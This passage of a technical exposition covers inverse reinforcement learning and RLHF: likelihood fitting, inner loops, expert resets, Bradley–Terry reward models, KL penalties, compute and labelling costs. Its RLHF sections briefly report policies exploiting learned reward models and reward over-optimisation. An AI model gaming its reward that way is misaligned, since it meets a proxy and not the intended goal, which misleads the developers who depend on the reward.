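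A small example shows how maximum likelihood rules out some rewards. Suppose the task is a single choice among three drawers, and the demonstrator opens the middle one in 8 demonstrations out of 10 and each of the others once. A zero reward predicts a random choice, which gives the ten recorded choices a probability of about 0.000017. If the middle drawer's reward is higher than the others' by $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, the model predicts the observed 80% and the recorded choices become about 99 times more probable. Maximum likelihood therefore rejects the zero reward, which Ng and Russell's test could not do. It still can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same choices. Adding 5 to all three rewards changes no probability, and in a longer task neither does potential-based shaping. If the demonstrator had opened the middle drawer all ten times, the likelihood would keep rising as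 the gap in reward grew, and only a limit or a penalty on the size of the reward would keep the estimated gap finite.

For a reward with parameters $\theta$, which can be a neural network, Zeng and colleagues give the gradient of the log-likelihood as

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

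Following the gradient raises the reward along the demonstrations and lowers it along the trajectories the current reward leads to. In the toy example, starting from zero, the gradient is $0.80 - 0.33 = 0.47$ for the middle drawer and $0.10 - 0.33 = -0.23$ for each of the others. The first average comes directly from the recordings, but the second requires $\pi_\theta$, and finding $\pi_\theta$ is a reinforcement learning problem in anything larger than a toy example.

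### The inner loop

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe IRL as a game between two algorithms. The reward player looks for a function $f$ that scores the expert above the learner, and the policy player looks for a policy that closes the gap:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{f} \; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f),$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ over an attempt of $T$ steps. In the commonest arrangement, each round has three steps:

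1. The reward player compares the demonstrations with trajectories from all the learner's policies so far, and picks an $f$ that separates them.
2. The policy player treats $f$ as the reward and runs reinforcement learning until it has a near-optimal policy. This is the inner loop.
3. The new policy makes some attempts, which go into the next comparison.

The rounds can stop when no permitted $f$ gives the expert a noticeably higher score than the learner. For the drawer, the first $f$ might reward any arm movement, because an untrained robot hardly moves with purpose. The robot then learns to wave its arm. The next $f$ rewards touching a handle, a later one rewards touching the middle handle, and so on. Each intermediate reward requires a policy training run, and the algorithm discards nearly all of these rewards.

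If one training run takes $C$ steps of practice and the reward needs $N$ revisions, IRL takes about $NC$ steps, compared with about $C$ for a frozen success classifier. The last inner loop produces a trained policy, so a separate second stage is needed only if somebody wants to use the reward elsewhere. Swamy and colleagues still find the arrangement counter-intuitive, because it solves imitation, the easier problem, by repeatedly solving reinforcement learning, the harder one. This much computation is manageable in small problems where a computer can list every state, and in problems with fast special-purpose planners. It becomes a serious problem when the policy player has to learn by trial and error.

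Two well-known adversarial methods don't run the inner loop to completion. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) alternates small updates to the policy and a classifier, as VICE does, but its classifier receives actions as well as states. GAIL produces a policy but no lasting reward, because the classifier's output depends on the policy it is currently being trained against.

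Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) keeps the alternation but builds the classifier out of a reward. In the form that Kim and colleagues give,

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The learner's own action probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ is known, so training only has to find $f$. The log-odds of this classifier are $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. When they are used as a reward, $f$ is the learned reward and $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ supplies the entropy bonus from the maximum-entropy problem. When the classifier can no longer tell the demonstrations from the learner's behaviour, $D$ is one half and $f$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. If the environment is deterministic, this $f$ is a reward up to potential-based shaping, so the ambiguity described above remains in AIRL.

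With partial updates, each round needs less computation, but training becomes less predictable. Zeng and colleagues note that adversarial methods can be unstable and sensitive to their settings. Finding where the current reward is high also still requires trial and error.

### An exponential worst case, and resets that avoid it

That search can take a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Swamy and colleagues prove this with a tree. The learner starts at the root, chooses one of $|A|$ branches at each of $T$ steps, and ends at one of $|A|^T$ leaves. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, so the rewards along the way give no information about the right path, and a policy player that searches from the root has to try leaf after leaf. Getting within half of the best possible return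 takes on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions. With 4 actions and 20 steps, that is $4^{20}$, or about $10^{12}$, which would take about 35 years at a thousand interactions a second.

Most of this effort is avoidable, because the demonstrations show the leftmost path. Standard IRL uses them only to choose the reward, not to search for a policy. Swamy and colleagues instead start the learner's practice in states taken from the demonstrations, a technique they call expert resets.

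One of their algorithms, moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP), works backwards. The learner first starts just before the end of a demonstration and learns the last action. It then starts one step earlier, tries a random action and follows the policy it has already learned the rest of the way, which teaches it the second-to-last action. A robot would practise the last centimetre of the pull, then the whole pull, then the grasp. After $T$ rounds it has a policy for every step without having had to find the path from the beginning. A second algorithm, no-regret moment matching (NRMM), starts from random moments in the demonstrations and improves a single policy for all steps, which suits long tasks better.

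To reach a training error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, each round takes at most on the order of

$$\log\!\left(\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right)\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

interactions, where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards. Lengthening the task from 20 steps to 40 multiplies $T^3$ by 8, while $4^T$ goes from about $10^{12}$ to about $10^{24}$. The bound leaves out constant factors, and $1/\epsilon^2$ can be very large, so it doesn't follow that resets save anything on a short task.

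Resets also require a way to put the learner into a chosen state. Most simulators provide one, but a physical robot doesn't, since nobody can start its arm halfway through pulling a drawer open, with the drawer already moving. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to meet this requirement in the real world.

The learner's shortfall relative to the expert can also grow faster with $T$ than in standard IRL. If $\bar\epsilon$ is the average training error, the learner's return can fall short of the expert's by as much as $\bar\epsilon T^2$, and Swamy and colleagues prove that no better general bound is possible for these two algorithms. In their example, the expert walks along the edge of a cliff. The learner walks perfectly except at the first step, where it falls off with probability $\bar\epsilon T$ and stays at the bottom until the attempt ends. This flaw adds little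 to the average training error because only one in $T$ practice runs begins at the first step, whereas every real attempt does. With $T = 100$ and an average error of 0.001, the learner falls in 10% of attempts and loses an average of 10 points per attempt, out of a possible 100. In standard IRL, the learner practises from the real starting state, so the training error includes this flaw at its full size and the shortfall grows only in proportion to $T$.

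### FILTER's compromise

Fast inverted loop training via expert resets (FILTER), also from Swamy and colleagues, mixes the two kinds of practice. With probability $\alpha$ the learner starts from a demonstrated state, and otherwise it makes an ordinary attempt. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives NRMM and setting it to 0 gives something very close to standard IRL. An engineer can lower $\alpha$ gradually during training or simply leave it at 0.5. The shortfall then satisfies

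$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \min\big(\bar\epsilon\, T^2,\; \bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}\, T\big),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the error from demonstrated states and $\bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ the error from ordinary starts. This falls short of a proof that mixing combines the speed of one method with the reliability of the other, because it doesn't tell us how small either error will become when the learner divides its practice between them. Swamy and colleagues say that proving more is difficult.

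The experimental support comes from five simulated tasks. In three, a body learns to run or hop, and in two, a four-legged robot crosses a large maze. The baseline was a considerably strengthened version of GAIL. FILTER found strong policies with significantly fewer interactions on four of the five tasks. Swamy and colleagues report learning curves over 10 runs but no overall speed-up factor. The curves measure interactions, so they don't show how many hours FILTER saved. In the running tasks, $\alpha = 0.5$ worked better than $\alpha = 1$. In the mazes, $\alpha = 1$ worked best, probably because the hard part is finding the way, which the demonstrations reveal.

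### Other ways to shorten the inner loop

After a small change to the reward, the old policy is usually still nearly right, so training a new one from scratch wastes most of the effort. Zeng and colleagues therefore use a single loop. Each iteration improves the policy by one step, samples one trajectory from it and one from the demonstrations, and moves the reward one step along the difference between the reward's gradients on the two trajectories. The gradient formula requires the optimal policy under the current reward, but the algorithm uses a policy that may lag behind, so Zeng and colleagues make the reward change more slowly than the policy.

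They prove that after on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates of each kind, the method comes within $\epsilon$ of a stationary point, where no small change to the reward improves the fit. Halving $\epsilon$ thus takes about four times as many updates. With a linear reward, a stationary point is the best fit overall, but with a neural network it may not be. The theorem assumes that each policy update uses exact values, but in practice an update is a few steps of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Two related methods, IQ-Learn and SQIL, save more computation by not fitting a separate reward.

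Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, keep the inner loop but give it access to the demonstrations, a method that needs no resets. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store past experience in a buffer and learn from random batches of it. Wu and Choudhury fill half of each batch with demonstrated steps, so the learner gets data on high-reward states before it can reach them. They also change how the algorithm estimates a state's value. It normally bases the estimate on the action that the current policy would take next, which is often poor early in training. For demonstrated states, they blend in the value of the expert's action.

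They tested both changes on four simulated bodies that learn to move. The table gives the number of iterations until the policy reached 70% of the expert's return, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Maximum-entropy IRL | With demonstrations in the batches | With the expert's next action as well | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 18 times |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 2.1 times |
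| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 | 3.4 times |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 2.6 times |

Each iteration uses 5,000 steps to train the policy and another 10,000 to collect trajectories for the reward update. The total on Walker2d therefore falls from about 4.4 million steps to about 1.3 million, which is still a lot for a physical machine that can break. However, with one alternative way of fitting the reward, the policy on Walker2d matched the expert's states more closely but did not do well on actual return.

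Shaping makes the reward hard to identify, but it could also make optimisation easier. An algorithm can replace a candidate reward with any shaped version without changing the best policy, and some versions are much easier to learn from. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, using a grid world of 25 squares. Their potential averages two values for each state, one for acting optimally and one for taking the best next action and then moving at random. Over 500 runs of 50,000 steps, the standard algorithm DQN learned faster from the shaped reward than from the original. With a reward from maximum-entropy IRL it failed, and the policy got stuck before reaching the goal. All three rewards have the same optimal policy, so a learned reward can imply the right behaviour and still be hard to train on.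 However, the potential requires the optimal values, and finding those already means solving the inner problem. Cooke and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and say that it does not yet reduce the computation IRL needs.

### Measured times

Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, timed Zeng and colleagues' single-loop method against a more elaborate one. Theirs trains the policy close to its optimum and then calculates how that optimum would shift if the reward changed. The result, the hypergradient, gives a better-informed reward update, but computing it involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the policy. A compressed "sketch" of the matrix reduces the work. The two tasks are CartPole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright, and a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical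 control problem. The table gives the average time for one outer iteration:

| Method | CartPole | LQR |
|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 510 s (3 runs) | 54 s (3 runs) |
| Hypergradient, full matrix | 1,464 s (1 run) | 1,038 s (8 runs) |
| Hypergradient, smallest sketch | 1,132 s (3 runs) | 996 s (3 runs) |

Sevriukov and colleagues allowed 24 hours of training, enough for about 170 iterations on CartPole, a small benchmark problem. Each iteration took 510 seconds on average, with a spread of 121 seconds, even though the method was designed to avoid a full inner loop. They do not name the hardware.

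The extra time per iteration did not clearly improve the policies. When the researchers trained new policies on the learned rewards, all three methods reached the maximum CartPole score of 500. On LQR, the expert scored −23.2, while policies trained on the single-loop reward scored −25.4 and those trained on the sketched version scored −28.6. The sketched version ranked trajectories more accurately, with a correlation to the true ranking of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for the single-loop reward.

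### What the computation buys

Behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly, needs none of this. It is ordinary supervised learning, and the robot doesn't have to move until training is over. But it learns only from states the expert visited, so one slip can take the robot somewhere the recordings don't cover, where its next action is likely to be wrong too. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step and never recovers, it spends about 5 steps of a 100-step task off course on average. If it always recovered in one step, the average would be 0.1 steps. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the average for the robot that never recovers, but only doubles it for the one that does.

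An IRL learner makes its own attempts during training, so it visits the states that its mistakes lead to. The learned reward scores those states low, and the policy learns to avoid or leave them. Wu and Choudhury tested this in a small tree-shaped task by replacing the learner's chosen action with a random one 20% of the time. The demonstrations contained no such slips, but the learner could correct one by stepping back up the tree. Behavioural cloning failed to recover after a slip, whereas IRL with demonstrations in its training batches recovered and earned higher returns.

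Playing out the consequences of each action can also show that the expert's action is the wrong one to copy. Swamy and colleagues describe a corridor with three rows, in which the goal is to stay out of the bottom row and the expert always walks down the middle. Suppose the learner's policy sometimes slips down a row at the second step. Cloning copies the expert's first step straight ahead, so a slip puts the learner in the bottom row for the rest of the attempt. By trying the alternatives, MMDP learns to move up first, which makes the later slip harmless, and it matches the expert's return. Both methods have the same worst-case bound, proportional to $T^2$, but MMDP reaches it only when the learner can't recover from mistakes, as with the cliff.

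This advantage may not appear everywhere. In the simulated running tasks, Swamy and colleagues found that simple behavioural cloning matched the expert with 25 demonstrations, so they had to add random disturbances to make the comparison informative. With ample demonstrations and a predictable environment, copying the actions may work just as well with a small fraction of the computation.

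## Learning a reward from comparisons

Fitting a reward to comparisons needs no inner loop, because both options are already recorded. The computer scores each option under the candidate reward and adjusts the reward if the preferred one doesn't score clearly higher. Most of the work is therefore in having people judge the pairs and in training the policy afterwards.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate, such as how to move a non-human body with many joints. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. The method is now best known for its use in language models.

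### The Bradley–Terry model

Let $x$ be a prompt and let $A$ and $B$ be two answers to it. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers $A$ as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the noisy-choice formula from the discussion of reward-rational choice, with two options and a reliability coefficient of 1. For a video clip, $r$ is the total reward over its steps. Similarly, the difference between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

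If $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the loss for that judgement is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose a reward model gives $A$ a score of 1.2 and $B$ a score of −0.3. The gap is 1.5, so the model predicts that 82% of people will prefer $A$. The loss is 0.20 if the next person prefers $A$ and 1.70 if they prefer $B$, and the gradient with respect to the gap is about 4.5 times as large in magnitude in the second case. Suppose ten people then judge the pair and seven choose $A$. The average loss is 0.65 at a gap of 1.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at a gap of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, where the model predicts the observed 70%.

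Reward gaps add up, so the model can rank two answers that nobody compared directly. If 70% of people prefer $A$ to $B$ and 70% prefer $B$ to a third answer $C$, the gap between $A$ and $C$ is about 1.7, and the model predicts that 84% will prefer $A$ to $C$. Real judgements may not follow this rule, especially when different people judge different pairs or care about different things.

As in IRL, only differences between rewards affect the predictions (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Here the undetermined constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons can't show whether one prompt received better answers overall than another. This doesn't affect the best policy, which only chooses among answers to a given prompt.

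The size of a gap is harder to interpret because it reflects how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. If nearly everyone notices a clumsy sentence but only 60% notice a dangerous error in a dose of medicine, the fitted gap for the clumsy sentence will be larger. When judges are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, the same problem that arose when a demonstrator opened the middle drawer all ten times. Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that no gap predicts more than 95% agreement.

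### Fitting the reward model

To build a reward model for a language model, engineers usually start with a network that already handles text. They replace its final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), with one that outputs a single number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the best-known example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained GPT-3, a general language model, to imitate answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. They then collected rankings of the model's own answers, fitted a reward model to the rankings, and trained the policy against that reward model.

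Each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once, so the network evaluates each answer once instead of up to eight times.

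The largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but the reward model had only 6 billion. Ouyang and colleagues chose the smaller size because it saved computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that fitting the reward model took about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. The estimate counts one 2,048-token text for each of the 33,000 prompts in the ranking data. Each prompt had several answers, so the true figure could be a few times higher.

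Ouyang and colleagues report that the final policy training of their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, so this is about $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly 2,000 times the estimate for the reward model. Even if the true figure for the reward model is nine times the estimate, fitting the reward took less than 0.5% of the computation used to train the policy. The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, far more than either.

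### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips of simulated robots, each one to two seconds long, and the average answer took three to five seconds. With 700 answers per task, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks, although training was less stable. The researchers also tested seven Atari games, using 5,500 answers per game, with mixed results. At the US minimum wage, five hours of labelling cost about $36, while a day of training on one rented graphics processor (GPU) cost about $25. Because these costs were already similar, the researchers concluded that reducing labelling further would bring diminishing returns.

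Judging text is slower. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. This took thousands of labeller hours, so each comparison took nearly two minutes or more on average. In an earlier project, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers considered poor, so this time the researchers also spent significant time writing detailed instructions, answering labellers' questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so much of the remaining disagreement comes from the task rather than careless labelling.

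Reward models improve slowly with more labels. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 would add a little over 3%. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8%. Disagreement between people also limits how accurate a reward model can be. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted the other labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy.

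Choosing pairs well can reduce the number of labels needed. Liu and colleagues show that the information from a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. For answers that differ equally in their features, a pair with $p = 0.5$ gives about five times as much information as one with $p = 0.95$. In practice, useful pairs are hard to identify. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

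Developers can also have a language model compare the answers instead of people. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reward model for helpfulness fitted to 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had judged. The developers had it judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs whose answers had clearly different average scores. They also chose pairs so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, to stop the reward model from favouring long answers. Using a model as the judge removes most of the human labour, but the reward model learns the judge's preferences, including any mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

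The table lists these labels alongside the resources used for policy training. The figures come from different tasks and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Project | Labels for the reward | Policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 comparisons, about 5 hours | About a day on one GPU |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 64,832 comparisons, thousands of hours | About 320 GPU-days for a model with 6.7 billion parameters |
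| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 60 petaflop/s-days for a model with 175 billion parameters |
| DeepSeek-AI, DeepSeek-R1 | 66,000 AI-judged pairs and 106,000 answers marked safe or unsafe | About 80 hours on 512 GPUs, mostly without a learned reward |

### Staying close to a reference policy

The reward model has learned from answers that existing policies wrote, and its scores may mean little for very different text. Most RLHF systems therefore penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that imitated human-written answers. With $\hat{R}$ as the learned reward, the aim is

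$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat{R}(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ that measured how reliably people choose. Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on and to stop it from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

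This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, let

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat{R}(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat{R}(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective for one prompt turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

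The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies every weight and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined doesn't change the best policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives one of three answers to a prompt, with the probabilities and learned rewards shown below.

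| | Answer 1 (reward 0) | Answer 2 (reward 1) | Answer 3 (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 5$ | 65% | 28% | 7% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.5$ | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | Almost 0% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

With a large $\beta$ the policy hardly changes, and most of the effort of learning a reward is wasted. With a small $\beta$ the policy gives the highest-scoring answer nearly every time, which is a serious problem if the reward of 2 was an error. A very small $\beta$ can lead to over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The reward and $\beta$ affect the policy only through their ratio, so a $\beta$ that suits one reward model may be wrong for another with a different scale. Liu and colleagues note that tuning this penalty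 can materially change how the final model behaves. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the trained policy does too, however high the answer's reward.

With only three possible answers, the best policy is easy to calculate. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute $Z(x)$ by summing over all of them. Standard RLHF therefore approaches the best policy by trial and error. Direct preference optimisation uses the formula for the best policy to avoid a separate reward model.

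### What a training step costs

The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy in many small, limited steps. Each step has three parts:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete answer, the reference policy supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and a value model estimates, token by token, how high the final score is likely to be.
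3. The algorithm updates the policy, making tokens more likely if the answer turned out better than the value model expected. It also updates the value model.

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *RPEG*, count six uses of a large model in each step: one to write answers, three to assess them and two to train. Writing is the slowest because the policy generates tokens one at a time, whereas the reward model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHFSpec*, found that writing answers took more than 68.4% of RLHF training time.

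Some of that time is spent waiting, because the next update can't start until the longest answers are finished. In a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, the median answer had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. Much of the hardware is therefore underused towards the end of each batch. Wang and colleagues measured one group of processors producing 1,453 tokens a second while working on 24 answers, and another producing 103 while working on one. Moving five answers from the busy group to the other raised their combined output from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens a second.

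Memory is the other large requirement. In a common set-up, a model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and the optimiser's records, while a frozen model needs about 2. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the policy and value model take 224 gigabytes, and the reward and reference models add 28. Imitating written answers, which requires only the policy, would take 112. These figures exclude memory for the text being processed. Stiennon and colleagues used a value model as large as the policy and kept their parameters separate, because sharing them could damage the policy early in training. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the value model doubles the computation for training.

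The reward model therefore accounts for a small part of the compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sketches a system for training a model with 70 billion parameters on 72 GPUs. It assigns 32 to writing answers, 32 to training and 8 to scoring, and the reward model uses 4 of those 8. The design is illustrative rather than measured, but it fits the memory calculation above. Most of the compute goes to reinforcement learning and would still be needed if somebody supplied a perfect reward function.

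Training without generating new answers saves much more compute. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares PPO with offline methods, which learn from a fixed collection of answers. With 100,000 samples each, PPO took 730 GPU-hours and the offline methods took 65. Part of this elevenfold difference is due to the PPO software, which had not been fully optimised.

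Better software has since made training faster. Besta and colleagues' system plans where and when each model runs. On up to 256 processors, it cut the time per step by a factor of up to 2.48 compared with the widely used system verl, with a median of about 1.49. Writing the next batch of answers while the policy is still learning from the last one also saves time, but *HetRL* (2025) notes that this needs a second copy of the policy and lowers accuracy, because some answers come from an out-of-date policy. Each machine added to write answers needs a current copy of the policy, and *RLHFless* (2026) describes keeping the copies synchronised as slow and expensive.

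### Where DeepSeek left the reward model out

Some tasks don't need a learned reward because a program can check the answer. DeepSeek-AI used such checks to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason through problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. The developers raise two objections to learned rewards that critics of the two-stage pipeline also make. They say they avoided neural reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training, and they add that retraining a reward model takes substantial computation and complicates the pipeline.

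DeepSeek-R1-Zero also shows how little of the computation these checks save. Its training took 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 101,000 GPU-hours, without any learned reward. Each of the 10,400 steps used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which adds up to more than 5 million answers, many of them very long. DeepSeek-AI did remove the value model, using an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If the 16 answers to a question have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, GRPO rates answer $i$ by

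$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

The average of the group takes the place of the value model's estimate, which saves memory but requires several answers to every question.

The developers went back to learned rewards for DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, because no program can check whether an essay is helpful. They used the helpfulness and safety reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage of reinforcement learning, because they had found that longer training could lead the policy to exploit these rewards. So the case *DeepSeek-R1* makes against learned rewards applies to tasks with checkable answers.

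### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor guide for training. Suppose it gives nonsense a score of −10, an adequate answer 1.00 and an excellent answer 1.01. If the policy already writes fluent text, nearly all its answers will score between 1.00 and 1.01.

To see what this does to learning, consider a policy that gives the excellent answer with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ and the adequate one otherwise, where training adjusts $\theta$. Ignoring the KL penalty, the expected reward changes with $\theta$ at the rate

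$$p(1-p)\,\big(\hat{R}_{\text{excellent}} - \hat{R}_{\text{adequate}}\big).$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.0025 for a gap of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a gap of 1. With the smaller gap, the objective is almost flat, so the policy barely changes. The large penalty for nonsense doesn't help, because the policy hardly ever writes any.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores for the policy's own answers to a prompt. Let $V$ be its average over the training prompts at the start of training. They prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of the order of $V^{-1/3}$, so dividing $V$ by 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The result holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. They also prove that training on a perfectly accurate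 reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate model gives a high enough score to a single good answer. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and some treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for every possible answer.

Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a strong existing reward model as the true reward so that they could measure it exactly, and fitted five ordinary reward models to preferences generated from it. These five correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers and had reward variances between 0.314 and 0.630. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order, which gave perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. They put all the rewards on the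 same scale to make the variances comparable.

The true reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary reward models worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in their robot tasks, where policies trained on 1,400 artificial comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward made progress easier to detect by giving credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

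Accuracy still matters, because variance only makes the policy move faster towards whatever the reward model scores highly. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but low in variance. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could start to fall.

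Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. A developer therefore can't tell from a public accuracy ranking which one to use. Multiplying all the scores by a constant widens the gaps between typical answers, but this isn't enough, because it also widens the gap between typical answers and nonsense and weakens the KL penalty. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which should enlarge small differences, but Razin and colleagues report that their theory's implications also hold for GRPO.

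### The three kinds of data side by side

In practice, developers often combine the three kinds of data. InstructGPT needed written demonstrations before it could use comparisons, so its developers paid for both. The table assumes a separate reward learned for each task from one kind of data, rather than a general reward model.

| | Success examples | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
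| Human effort | Pictures of the finished task; in one robot system, about 80 images and 25 to 75 yes-or-no answers per task | Complete performances by someone who can do the task; 25 were ample in simulated running tasks | Judgements by people who need not be able to do the task; 700 for a simulated robot, tens of thousands for a language model |
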